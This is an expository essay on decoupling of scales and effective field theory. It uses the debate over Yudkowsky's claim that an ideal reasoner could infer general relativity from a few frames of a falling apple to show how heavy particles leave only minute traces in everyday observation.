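# Decoupling of scales and the limits of inferring fundamental physics from everyday observation

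## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

In general, what happens at low energies and over long distances depends only weakly on what happens at high energies and over short distances. This is called the decoupling of scales. Chemists assembled the periodic table decades before anyone knew that atoms have nuclei, and engineers design bridges without a theory of quarks. Two connected bodies of theory explain why scales decouple. An effective field theory describes the particles and forces that matter below some energy, and summarises the effects of everything heavier in a few measured numbers. The renormalization group is a procedure for calculating how those numbers change as one averages away short-distance detail.

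Decoupling makes inference hard for the same reason that it makes prediction easy. If water behaves almost the same whatever happens at very short distances, we can learn almost nothing about those distances by watching it. The question is how much of fundamental physics an ideal reasoner could work out from everyday observation. An ideal reasoner is limited by its data and starting assumptions but not by computing power. Everyday observation means what unaided senses or an ordinary camera record, without apparatus built to isolate one effect.

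### The falling apple

The question has a well-known form in the debate on risks from artificial intelligence. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on those risks, published *That Alien Message*, a short story with a moral about how little use people make of their data. *That Alien Message* claims that a perfect reasoner connected to a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame of a falling apple. The reasoner might even think of the theory from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass.

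Readers soon extended this to much more than gravity. In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long rebuttal, and some commenters on the LessWrong copy, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, made such broader arguments. One replied that apples and grass could not exist in a purely Newtonian world because they depend on organic chemistry and nuclear reactions, so their existence favours quantum mechanics plus general relativity. Another guessed that general relativity or a quantum field theory takes less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes.

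These arguments conflate three targets. The first is the laws of motion and gravity, including whether Newton's or Einstein's account of falling bodies is right. The second is quantum mechanics, the framework in which atoms have discrete energy levels and light arrives in packets. The third is the particle content of the world, meaning the list of elementary particles with their masses and charges. Physicists have a joint answer to all three that works under ordinary conditions. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021), calls it the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. But the pieces are logically separate, so evidence for one can leave the others undecided. General relativity works with almost any kind of matter, and quantum mechanics would apply just as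 well to a world with different particles.

### Entertain, rank, fix

Entertaining, ranking and fixing a theory are different tasks, and which task is meant matters as much as which theory is the target. Entertaining a theory means having it among one's hypotheses, ranking it means placing it above most of its rivals, and fixing it means ruling the rivals out. Much of the dispute over the apple comes from people having different tasks in mind.

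Yudkowsky claims only that general relativity would be a hypothesis "under direct consideration", and perhaps not the dominant one compared with Newtonian mechanics. titotal acknowledges attacking a stronger claim, that the machine would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a decently high one after one frame of apple and one of grass. titotal concedes that the passage could instead mean that the machine invents the equations while playing with mathematics, but finds that reading uninteresting because a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's law. The LessWrong wiki's summary, reproduced in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, is weaker and mentions only principles "on the order of Galilean gravity", such as the fact that the apple's distance grows as the square of the time. One commenter on titotal's essay observed that "dominant" could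 mean either a probability above one half or just a higher probability than any single rival, which may still be small when there are many rivals.

A reasoner can entertain a physical theory using only mathematics, without any data. Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry that general relativity uses long before Einstein needed it. The modest reading, that a reasoner could entertain the right theory, is therefore hard to refute, but it gives the reasoner little to act on. Anyone who wants to build something with the knowledge needs at least a ranking of the candidate theories.

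### Priors and likelihoods

Bayesian updating is the standard account of how a ranking should change with evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior, the probability it has before the data come in. Each also has a likelihood, the probability it assigns to the data that did come in. Multiply the two, rescale so that everything sums to one, and the result is the updated probability. For a pair of rivals the rule is simpler still:

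odds after the data = odds before the data × ratio of the likelihoods

Suppose a reasoner initially favours hypothesis A over B by 100 to 1, then sees data that are a thousand times more probable under B than under A. The reasoner should now favour B by 10 to 1. If the data are equally probable under both hypotheses, the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favour of A, however much data there is.

Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity are close to that last situation. For apples and other slow bodies in weak gravity, general relativity predicts very nearly the same force as Newton's law. A commenter on titotal's essay concluded that observing this force does not favor either theory, so any preference has to come from the prior. People disagree about which theory is simpler, and hence which deserves the higher prior, but that disagreement is about the mathematics rather than the apple's motion.

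*That Alien Message* states three limits on what can be inferred from data. One further bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. And a bit carries no information about a quantity if the two are uncorrelated across the worlds the reasoner thinks possible. Yudkowsky argues that these limits are very generous, which is true for an arbitrary message. Decoupling is relevant to the third limit because it gives a physical reason why the correlation between an everyday picture and a heavy particle, though perhaps never exactly zero, can be too small to use.

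### Energy and length

Physicists usually sort phenomena by energy, and they count energy per particle in electronvolts (eV), where 1 eV is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Energy and length are two sides of one scale. A wave of shorter wavelength carries more energy per packet, so finer detail takes more energetic probes to resolve. The conversion is

length = ħc / energy

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. CODATA (2025), the standard compilation of physical constants, gives ħc as 197.327 MeV fm. An MeV is a million electronvolts, and a femtometre (fm) is 10⁻¹⁵ metres.

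| Phenomenon | Energy per particle | Matching length |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal motion at room temperature | 0.025 eV | 8 × 10⁻⁶ m |
| Visible light | about 2 eV | 10⁻⁷ m |
| Processes in atomic nuclei | about 1 MeV (10⁶ eV) and up | 2 × 10⁻¹³ m and below |
| W boson | 80 GeV (8 × 10¹⁰ eV) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ m |
| Planck energy | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m |

(The lengths hold for light and for anything else moving near light speed. A slow air molecule has a much shorter wavelength than the top row suggests, because its mass adds to its momentum.)

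The W boson carries the weak force, which drives some kinds of radioactive decay. The CMS Collaboration measured its mass as 80,360.2 ± 9.9 MeV in *High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment*. The Planck energy is the combination of ħ, c and Newton's constant at which physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to become strong. The W boson's rest energy is 40 billion times the energy of a photon of visible light, and the Planck energy is about 10¹⁷ times the W boson's rest energy.

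The energy of each particle matters, not the total. An apple of 0.1 kg that has fallen half a metre carries about half a joule, or 3 × 10⁹ GeV. That is more than two hundred thousand times the energy of the proton collisions from which CMS measured the W boson. But the apple's energy is spread over some 6 × 10²⁵ protons and neutrons, so each has only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ eV. The random motion of a molecule in a warm room has half a million times that energy.

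### An effective theory at the seaside

Water waves show what an effective theory is without any quantum field theory. LibreTexts' *Water*, a chapter of an online physics textbook, treats the sea as a frictionless liquid that nothing can compress. It adds up the energy that a standing wave stores in gravity, in surface tension and in motion, and requires the total to stay constant. The result relates the wave's frequency to its wavelength:

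ω² = (gk + Tk³/ρ) tanh(kL)

Here ω is 2π times the frequency and k is 2π divided by the wavelength, while g is the acceleration due to gravity, L the depth, ρ the density and T the surface tension. For a swell 100 metres long in deep water, the formula gives a speed of about 12.5 metres per second and a crest every 8 seconds. The calculation involves no quarks or molecules. The attraction between water molecules matters only through T, about 72 dynes per centimetre, which one can measure without knowing that molecules exist.

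Someone who times the waves can work backwards to g and, from small ripples, to the ratio T/ρ. This ratio is all they can learn from the waves about what water is made of, and any other liquid with the same ratio would make the same waves. The effect of surface tension also shrinks at longer wavelengths. Its size relative to the effect of gravity is Tk²/ρg, which is about 3 for ripples one centimetre long and about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for the 100-metre swell. An observer who saw only the swell would have to time it to roughly one part in a hundred million to detect surface tension.

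Particle physicists find the same pattern at smaller scales. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out that quantum mechanics needs only the masses and electric charges of nuclei to describe atoms, and that without a deeper theory those numbers have to come from experiment. The *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) add that working back from the low-energy theory to the high-energy one is almost impossible without already knowing all the heavy particles. The difficulty is that many more fundamental theories, called high-energy completions, can reduce to exactly the same effective theory at low energy, as Carroll notes in a 2013 blog post, *How Quantum Field Theory Becomes “Effective”*.

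### Three small ratios

We don't notice deeper physics in daily life because certain ratios are tiny. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (Penco, 2020) lists several kinds of these ratios, called "expansion parameters", and three matter for the apple.

The energy ratio, E/M, compares the energy of a process with the mass of a heavy particle, both in electronvolts. In Penco's toy example, two light particles scatter by exchanging a heavy one. When E is far below M, the process cannot create the heavy particle, and a simpler theory in which the light particles interact directly at a point gives the same answer up to corrections of order E²/M². With visible light for E and the W boson for M, the ratio is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and its square about 6 × 10⁻²². Penco concludes that when measurements are too coarse to detect corrections of order E²/M², Occam's razor favours the theory without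 the heavy particle. A prior that gives simpler theories more weight would then push the ideal reasoner away from the truth.

The speed ratio, v/c, compares an object's speed with that of light. An apple that has dropped half a metre moves at about 3 metres per second, so its v/c is about 10⁻⁸. Relativistic corrections to its motion typically scale as the square of this ratio, about 10⁻¹⁶. Whether a ratio is small enough to ignore depends on the instruments. Seth Koren's thesis, *The Hierarchy Problem* (2020), gives the example of students rolling balls down ramps, who can ignore atoms and special relativity unless they have a scanning tunnelling microscope and an atomic clock.

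The action ratio, ħ/S, is Planck's constant ħ divided by the action S of a motion. The action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the motion's duration. For the same apple, with potential energy measured from the point of release, S is about 0.1 joule-seconds. Since ħ is about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, the ratio is about 10⁻³³, and quantum effects on the apple's path are far too small to detect.

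Only the energy ratio is decoupling in the strict sense. Decoupling means that heavy particles affect low-energy processes only by shifting constants that have to be measured anyway, and through corrections that shrink as the heavy mass grows. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning in physics, describes the wider property, autonomy of scales, as the insensitivity of low-energy observables to high-energy inputs. Relativity and quantum mechanics are not such inputs, because they hold at every energy. Relativistic effects are negligible only for slow things, and quantum effects only for things with a large action. Both matter in an ordinary video frame, since the light that forms the picture travels at c and the electrons that give the apple its colour have actions comparable to ħ. Heavy particles have no comparable effect on the picture, because the camera responds to photons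 of two or three electronvolts whatever the scene.

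## The case that a few frames would go a long way

Yudkowsky argues for the apple claim through a story in which humans take the machine's role. *That Alien Message* imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand has Einstein's ability. One night the stars begin to flicker. Every 1.005 seconds, a single star becomes brighter or dimmer by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that the changes reach Earth in step. Nobody can find a pattern in the stars' positions, so most people treat the sequence of brights and dims as bits and study that.

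### The message from the stars

After 96 bits, the sequence is clearly not random. Two random groups of 32 bits would differ in about 16 places, but the second group differs from the first in only 7, and the third from the second in 9. After 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the sequence starts to almost repeat itself. Since 16,384 is 512 groups of 32, the natural guess is a picture that arrives row by row, with 32 bits for each cell. The flickering stops after 256 rows, when Earth has received 4,194,304 bits (half a megabyte) in about a month and a half.

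The physicists then ask what kind of world would produce such a picture. After years of scrutiny, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a space of five dimensions, three of which behave differently from the other two. The other is that the grid encodes a cellular automaton, a rule that repeatedly updates each cell from the state of its neighbours. To guard against overfitting, people occasionally give bright students who have never seen the sequence only the first 32 rows, then test the students' models on the other 224. These students keep arriving at the same two theories. People have also fitted elaborate models to the whole grid, but everyone assumes these are worthless.

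Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits already fit small movements of objects in the five-dimensional space, and they look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. The physicists can now estimate velocities, and they write down equations of motion that do fairly well. But acceleration takes three pictures. For positions x₁, x₂ and x₃ at equal intervals Δt,

acceleration ≈ (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) / Δt²

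The third grid supplies this and requires a major revision of the theory. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as predicted.

This is presumably why Yudkowsky chose the third frame of the apple. At 30 frames per second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 centimetres further in each interval than in the one before, a difference that an ordinary webcam could show at close range.

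Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He argues that a perfect reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, and that our own civilisation would be too, given ten years for each frame. Mathematicians would still have invented calculus without ever watching a ball accelerate, for example to solve optimisation problems, and would still have vector spaces and projections without ever seeing a flat picture of a solid object. On this view, the hypotheses come mostly from mathematics, and the frames are needed only to select among them.

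Several readers objected that the people in the story have much more than the grids to work with. They have a planet, centuries of established physics and the theory of evolution, and they understand the alien world by modifying what they know of their own. A machine that had seen only three frames would have none of this. One reader replied, correctly, that it could still work out a great deal of mathematics by itself. But it would also need a prior over which structures tend to occur in physical worlds, which mathematics alone would not provide.

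### How much one bit can teach

Of the three limits that Yudkowsky accepts, the first, that one bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, is easy to derive. Suppose that every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and that the hypotheses predicting a 1 hold a share p of the probability. A 1 then arrives with probability p and eliminates the share 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates the share p. On average,

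expected share eliminated = 2p(1 − p) ≤ ½

On average, a bit eliminates the most probability when p, the chance that it is a 1, is ½. A single surprising bit can eliminate much more than this average. If p is 0.01, a 1 eliminates 99% of the probability, but it turns up only one time in a hundred. If all the surviving hypotheses predict the same bit, as with a redundant message, receiving it eliminates nothing.

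These limits leave a lot of room. Thirty bits that each halve the field are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion, and the 4,194,304 bits of the first grid could in principle pick one out of a set so large that its size has more than 1.2 million digits. The reasoner doesn't have to be perfect, since one that eliminates only a quarter of the field with each bit still gets from a billion hypotheses to one in about 72 bits. Yudkowsky thinks that human science falls short of the ideal by vastly more than this. He complains that when people hear that learning from data is bounded, they imagine a bound of a familiar size, though a bound can be enormous, like the one on the power output of a supernova.

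His standard for the ideal is Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian inference over all computable hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints out data, and its prior weight depends only on its length:

weight = 2^(−length of the program in bits)

Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The reasoner runs all the programs, throws out those whose output disagrees with the data so far, and predicts with the rest. In the story, this would mean simulating every universe with simple physics and looking for those that contain an Earth where the stars flicker in the observed order. Even the faintest correlation between a bit and some feature of the world would then count as evidence.

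No real computer can carry this out, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish, but it serves as an upper limit. The same is true of AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions with the help of Solomonoff's prior. Legg's (2008) thesis reports that such agents provably set an upper bound on the performance of general-purpose agents that a computer could run. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anything to get near the limit. He would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently.

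### Counting bits

The most concrete version of the case is one commenter's comparison of a kilobyte of physical laws with a couple of megabytes of images. The commenter thought titotal had pictured the machine as a clever human with a physics problem, and preferred to picture something like AIXI. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, and a couple of megabytes is about 16 million, or 2,000 times as much. A theory 8,000 bits long starts with a tiny weight, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, but 8,000 bits of evidence favoring it over its rivals would offset that.

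The commenter also listed what the machine might infer on the way. Nearby pixels resemble each other in two directions, so the data form a picture, and whoever built the camera probably lives in three dimensions. The machine might also infer time from successive pictures and a light source from shadows. Another commenter, replying to Yudkowsky's story, took five minutes to list what a video of a falling rock would reveal, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air (from small departures from free fall), the composition of the rock, the structure of the lens, and the colours that the camera's makers can see. A later reply objected that a webcam may be too coarse to detect air drag on a rock, and that a camera storing three numbers per pixel discards most of the spectrum.

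A small example shows how this kind of accounting works. The cost of a hypothesis in bits is

total = laws + bridge rules and scene + whatever is left unexplained

Bridge rules are the part of a hypothesis that describes how the physical world produces the data, such as the pixels of a camera. The hypothesis with the smaller total number of bits is more probable, and each bit of difference changes the odds by a factor of two.

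Suppose a program has already located the apple in each frame and recorded its height as a whole number from 0 to 1,023, which takes 10 bits. One hypothesis is just a list of the heights. Another is that the apple has constant acceleration. Suppose the formula for this takes 40 bits, and the starting height, starting speed and acceleration take 10 bits each. In a longer clip, the formula will sometimes be wrong by a pixel in either direction, and correcting it takes about 1.6 bits per frame.

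| Cost in bits | 3 frames | 20 frames |
|---|---|---|
| List of heights | 30 | 200 |
| Constant acceleration: formula and constants | 70 | 70 |
| Constant acceleration: corrections | 0 | 32 |
| Constant acceleration: total | 70 | 102 |

After 20 frames, constant acceleration is ahead by 98 bits, or odds of about 3 × 10²⁹ to 1. After three frames it is behind by 40 bits, or odds of about a trillion to one against it. Any three heights fit some constant acceleration, so three frames can't test the idea. With these numbers, the formula first comes out ahead at the ninth frame.

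The 40 bits are a guess, and the example gives the machine less data than real frames would. Real frames contain thousands of pixels, and if leaves or other apples are also falling, one formula can describe them all, so its length is counted only once. An ideal reasoner would also still consider a hypothesis with odds of a trillion to one against it. The example is consistent with Yudkowsky's actual wording, but not with the stronger readings of it.

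Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same heights as the simple formula to within a pixel, so each needs the same 32 bits of corrections, and its extra laws only make the total description longer. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), a paper that treats physical laws as ways of compressing observations, describes general relativity's advantage as a compact explanation of "previously unexplained deviations from Newton's predictions". If the footage contains no measurable deviations, general relativity has none to compress. In that case, if its program is 500 bits longer than Newton's, the odds against it are 2⁵⁰⁰ to 1 whether the footage has three frames or three million.

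Some of Yudkowsky's defenders answer that general relativity may be the shorter theory. titotal points out that it takes more code to simulate, and one defender replied that this confuses simplicity with speed, because a theory can be elegant as an equation and still be laborious to solve. The reply is partly right, since Solomonoff's prior doesn't penalise slow programs. But the program has to print pixels, so it must contain some method of solving the equations, however crude, and that method adds to the program's length.

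### The cost of the camera

The bit-counting argument compares the size of the images with the size of the laws. Another commenter on titotal's essay replied that most of a hypothesis is neither images nor laws. To predict pixels, AIXI also needs bridge rules, which connect the laws to the pixels. These specify that a camera is taking a picture on an Earth-sized planet with apples on it, and the commenter thought them much more complex than the laws of physics. AIXI penalises every bit equally, whether it belongs to a law or a bridge rule, so the commenter guessed that after a few frames it would mostly favour hypotheses with more complicated laws than Newton's and simpler bridge rules. The cellular automaton in *That Alien Message* is a good example, because its bridge rules need almost no bits if the cells of the grid are the whole world.

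The advocate of bit-counting conceded the point and offered new estimates. Perhaps the bridge rules amount to a hundred or a thousand items, each as complex as Newtonian physics, and could still fit into a few megabytes. For a video of an apple falling in a forest, the advocate thought a gigabyte would plausibly be enough and would be surprised if it took a terabyte. A better reply doesn't depend on these guesses. Newton's theory and Einstein's both require a description of the camera, the planet and the apple, so the bits spent on that description cancel when the reasoner compares the two. Long bridge rules favour only rival theories that don't include a camera. Those rivals should become less plausible as the footage gets longer, because a solid object seen from one side explains many regularities that a world of coloured cells would have to list separately.

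In a different LessWrong discussion, a commenter tried to show that the first bridge rules can be short, using the example of a ray tracer, a program that draws a scene by following lines from a viewpoint to the objects they hit. A basic ray tracer takes 35 lines of JavaScript and contains geometry but nothing about atoms. Given a red sphere, a green plane, a blue plane and a bright sphere for the Sun, it should reproduce much of a picture of an apple above a lawn, including the shading. The commenter expected the best possible compression of photographs to consist of a similar model of the scene and a table of corrections, but admitted that existing lossless formats do not work this way.

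An opponent in the same discussion posted a megabyte of readings from a hardware system. Anyone can discover that a slowly changing four-byte value recurs every 20 bytes, but that does not reveal what the value measures. The opponent also stressed that there are many ways to encode an image and that trying them all would take a long time. An ideal reasoner would have the time, but missing context would still be an obstacle unless something else in the data made up for it.

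More data doesn't necessarily help, because many of the bits may be irrelevant. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, titotal gives the example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on, which reveals hardly more than a toy camera would. Ordinary photographs have a milder form of this problem, since much of what remains after compression is sensor noise and incidental detail, such as the position of each leaf. These bits eliminate only hypotheses about sensors and leaves. The 16 million bits in the counting argument are therefore an upper limit on how much the images could reveal about physics, not an estimate of how much they would.

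### Attempts at a test

One early commenter asked Yudkowsky for a proof of concept, which would mean building a computable approximation to AIXI, showing it a bent blade of grass or three frames of a ball, and seeing whether it derived general relativity. Yudkowsky answered that this evidence would take a great deal to obtain, because anyone with an AI capable of passing the test would either have made it safe already or be about to die.

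In June 2022 a LessWrong user ran a more modest test, *Contest an alien message*, which gave participants a file of bits and two weeks to work out what had generated it. According to *Alien message contest solution*, they succeeded in two days. The source was a short program, a continuous version of a tag system, which repeatedly rewrites a list by a fixed rule. One participant noticed that some early numbers were half of ones before them, and worked out the rule from there.

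This is evidence that people can recover a short program from its output alone. But the organiser had chosen a source with a short program, and the file recorded the output directly, without a camera or noise. The numbers were also in a standard computer format, which at least one reader found disappointingly easy. The participants knew that format from their own computers, much as the scientists in the story already know physics.

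An older example has a similar weakness. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data* (SforSingularity, 2009) discusses Yudkowsky's claim in connection with a program that had found laws of motion from data. A commenter pointed out that the experimenters had used heavy parts and short runs, so that air resistance hardly mattered, and had told the program to look for conserved quantities. The commenter thought the instruction was fair because a general-purpose AI could have the same rule built in. The experimenters' choice of system helped the program more, because for most of history air and friction hid the laws of motion from people who watched things fall every day.

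### A few minutes of video

Other people on LessWrong have made much stronger claims than Yudkowsky's. One commenter argued that almost any video a few minutes long would be enough to derive Newtonian physics, and "probably even sufficient to derive relativity and quantum physics". The commenter thought experiments had served mainly to create agreement among scientists, and gave the example of Einstein, who worked from thought experiments and a few facts such as the constancy of the speed of light. The commenter believed these facts could be recovered from common visual artefacts.

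A few minutes of video are certainly better than a few frames. Three minutes of uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second come to about 34 gigabytes, or 2.7 × 10¹¹ bits. The commenter estimated that general relativity could be written in a few thousand bits of Python code. When an opponent objected that many wrong models would also fit a short video, the commenter agreed but denied that any of them would be remotely as simple. For instance, neural networks can fit nearly anything but need megabytes of parameters.

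This reply works against neural networks but not against Newton's theory, which is also short and fits the same video. To separate the two, the commenter suggested including the night sky, claiming that any picture of it shows gravitational lensing, the bending of light by mass, and that people before Einstein simply lacked a good explanation for it. In fact, astronomers first measured the bending in 1919, after Einstein had predicted it, and they needed a solar eclipse to do so. Starlight that grazes the Sun shifts by 1.75 arcseconds, while each pixel of a camera that spreads a 60-degree view over 4,000 pixels covers 54 arcseconds. Night pictures also don't include the Sun. The commenter was willing to bet that AI models would derive something like relativity from video alone within 15 years, but that result would depend heavily on what the video shows.

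Not all of Yudkowsky's sympathisers go this far. The defender who distinguished simplicity from speed thought Yudkowsky would endorse the claim that general relativity is simpler than Newton's theory, but chose not to defend the claim about three frames, writing that it might be an overstatement and that nothing important depended on it.

In 2024 Arthur Frost adapted Yudkowsky's story for an animated video, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script. The script keeps the stars, the grids and the limit on how much one can learn from a bit, but it drops the words about expectation from that limit and so wrongly implies that no single bit can do better than halve one's uncertainty. It also omits the sentence about the apple and general relativity, though this is hardly a retraction, since Frost rewrote most of the text for a general audience. The script states a premise that the original left mostly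 to its discussion of Solomonoff induction. The scientists succeed with about sixteen million bits because they assume from the start that the other world obeys mathematical laws, and that those laws are probably simple.

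## How effective field theory hides high-energy physics

Heavy particles leave only minute corrections in everyday phenomena. For these particles, decoupling is therefore a specific reason to doubt the assumption that a few frames contain the evidence and people merely fail to use it. The physicists who worked this out were writing about atoms, nuclear forces, magnets and superconductors, not Yudkowsky's apple, so applying their results to the apple goes a step beyond their work.

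### Exchanging a heavy particle

Particles exert forces on each other by exchanging other particles. The simplest exchange has an amplitude, a number whose square gives the probability of the process:

amplitude = g² / (q² + M²)

Here M is the mass of the exchanged particle, g is its coupling (how strongly it interacts with the other two particles), and q is the momentum it transfers. The formula omits factors that depend on spin and uses units in which ħ and c equal 1, so momenta and masses are both measured in electronvolts.

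If M is zero, as it is for the photon, the amplitude is g²/q². This grows as q falls, which is why electric forces reach over long distances. If M is much larger than q, we can expand the fraction:

g² / (q² + M²) = (g²/M²) × (1 − q²/M² + q⁴/M⁴ − …)

The leading term does not depend on q. It describes particles that interact only when they meet at a point, with strength g²/M². An observer whose instruments detect only this term learns the ratio g/M and nothing else about the exchanged particle. A particle twice as heavy with twice the coupling would produce the same measurements. To find g and M separately, the observer has to detect the next term, which is smaller by a factor of q²/M².

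The weak force looked like this to physicists for half a century. In 1933 Enrico Fermi explained beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino, by letting all four particles interact at a point. The strength of this interaction is Fermi's constant, G_F, about 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻². Physicists now know that the particles exchange a W boson, and equating the two descriptions gives

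G_F/√2 = g² / (8M_W²)

Manohar (2018) points out in *Introduction to Effective Field Theories* that physicists used Fermi's theory to calculate weak decays before they knew the W boson's mass. From the Fermi constant G_F alone, they could infer only that the mass was 123 GeV times the weak coupling g. The measured mass of 80.36 GeV implies a g of 0.65, but a mass of 8 GeV with a g of 0.065, or 161 GeV with a g of 1.3, would have given the same G_F.

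The next term is harder to detect at lower energies. When a muon (a heavier relative of the electron, with a mass of 106 MeV) decays, q is at most about the muon's mass, so q²/M_W² is at most about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. For visible light, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹. For comparison, the best atomic clocks are accurate to somewhat better than one part in 10¹⁸.

Even the leading term is tiny in ordinary matter. Manohar, in *Effective Field Theories*, an earlier set of lectures from 1996, estimates that ignoring the weak force in hydrogen causes a relative error in the energy levels of about (m_e α/M_W)². Here m_e is the electron's mass and α, about 1/137, is the strength of the electric force. Their product, 3.7 keV, is the electron's typical momentum in the atom, so the error is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. An observer would need that accuracy to notice W exchange at all, and roughly the square of it, 5 × 10⁻³⁰, to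 separate g from M. (Effects that distinguish left from right are easier to find, because the electric and strong forces produce none.)

An observer could still make an educated guess about the short-distance scale. Manohar compares this to measuring the electric potential of a cluster of charges from far away. The potential is a sum of terms proportional to increasing powers of a/r, where a is the size of the cluster and r the distance, and each term has an unknown coefficient. One can estimate a by finding a value that makes all the coefficients roughly equal to one. Similarly, someone who knew G_F and expected g to lie between 0.1 and 1 would correctly place the W boson's mass between 12 and 123 GeV. But this estimate requires both G_F and the expectation about g. Manohar also considers a cluster that consists of smaller clumps. To find the size of the clumps from a distance, one must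 notice patterns in the coefficients, which is much easier for someone who already knows that there is a shorter scale to look for.

Symmetry can make a heavy particle even harder to detect. In *Quantum Gravity in Everyday Life*, Burgess (2003) analyzes a model with one massless and one heavy particle. When the massless particles scatter off each other, a symmetry of the model cancels the first two terms of the expansion, and the scattering rate falls at least as fast as (E/M)⁸, where E is the scattering energy and M is the heavy particle's mass. For the energy of visible light and a mass like the W boson's, (E/M)⁸ is about 10⁻⁸⁵.

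### Heavy particles in loops

The expansion works because q is small. But quantum theory also allows processes in which a particle briefly splits into others that then recombine. These processes form closed loops in Feynman diagrams, the sketches physicists use to organise such calculations. The particles in a loop can have any momentum, so the calculation has to add up contributions from every energy, including those far above M. It is therefore not obvious that heavy particles should still drop out.

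Heavy particles usually have little effect on low-energy measurements, which is called decoupling. *TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements* (2010) gives the example of Julian Schwinger, who calculated a small correction to the electron's magnetism from a photon loop. His result agreed well with experiment even though he ignored the weak force. Without decoupling, the particles that carry the weak force would have contributed about as much as the photon.

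Thomas Appelquist and James Carazzone proved the general result in 1975. As *The Standard Model as an Effective Field Theory* (2017) explains, their theorem concerns massless force carriers, similar to photons, that interact with heavy fermions (matter particles such as electrons and quarks). It covers every diagram in which only force carriers enter and leave while heavy fermions circulate inside. If the momenta of the force carriers are small compared with the fermions' mass, the loop can rescale the coupling and the field, and everything else that it does shrinks as a power of the mass. The same reasoning extends to many other theories. Schematically,

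full theory = effective theory with adjusted constants + corrections of order E²/M²

*Appearing Out of Nowhere* (2014), a philosophical study of spacetime in quantum gravity, mentions three of the theorem's conditions. The full theory must be renormalizable, meaning that a finite number of measured constants can absorb all of its infinities. The light and heavy masses must be well apart, and the energies must be far below the heavy masses. *Hadronic and radiative decays of the tau lepton* (2013) adds that the theory must not have chiral fermions, whose left-handed and right-handed forms interact differently, or spontaneous symmetry breaking, in which the lowest-energy state lacks a symmetry of the equations. The proof also works order by order in powers of the coupling, so it assumes that such an expansion makes sense. The Standard Model violates some of these conditions, and *Chiral Symmetries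 in the Standard Model of Particle Physics and its Extensions* (2026) notes important exceptions.

Heavy particles do influence ordinary matter, through the "adjusted constants". Manohar's example is the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. If its mass doubled while the couplings at very high energies stayed the same, the proton would become about 5% heavier and the strength of the electric force would change slightly. The top quark therefore affects every atom in the apple. But a physicist who calculates hydrogen's energy levels takes α and the proton's mass from measurements, and once these are known, the top quark's mass makes almost no further difference.

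The top quark contributes to the proton's mass, but we cannot infer the top quark's mass from the proton's without already knowing the high-energy couplings. We cannot change the top quark's mass and observe the effect on the proton. We measure only a single proton mass, 938.27 MeV, which is compatible with many top masses because different high-energy couplings could compensate for them.

*TASI Lectures on Effective Field Theory and Precision Electroweak Measurements* points out that physicists build large colliders because heavy particles decouple. If such particles left clear traces at low energies, it would make more sense to spend the money on more precise low-energy experiments.

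### The muon's contribution to hydrogen

Hydrogen shows how both parts of the theorem work in practice. The photons that carry the electric force between the proton and the electron can briefly turn into a charged particle and its antiparticle. This effect, called vacuum polarization, makes the electric force slightly stronger at short distances. For a particle of mass m with the same charge as the electron, and for q well below m, the effective strength is

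α(q) ≈ α × (1 + αq² / (15πm²))

The α on the right is the strength measured at long distances. It already includes the loop's contribution to the electron's apparent charge, which is not particularly small but which nobody can observe separately. The rest of the loop's effect depends on q²/m² and is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ even for electrons in the loop, with q at 2 eV.

The electron in a hydrogen atom has a much higher momentum than that, so the effect on the energy levels is larger. *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024) gives the leading shift for the states in which the electron can reach the nucleus. Leaving out a small correction for the proton's recoil, it is

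shift = −(4/15) × (α/π) × (α⁴/n³) × m_e c² × (m_e/m)²

where n numbers the energy levels. The only difference between an electron loop and a muon loop is the last factor. The muon is 206.77 times as heavy as the electron, so its contribution is smaller by the square of this, or about 43,000. The CODATA formulas put the contribution of hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, at 0.671 times that of the muon. For the ground state, with energies expressed as frequencies, the shifts are:

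| Particles in the loop | Shift of the ground state |
|---|---|
| Electrons | 217 MHz |
| Muons | 5.1 kHz |
| Hadrons | 3.4 kHz |
| Top quarks (estimated from the same formula) | 0.0025 Hz |

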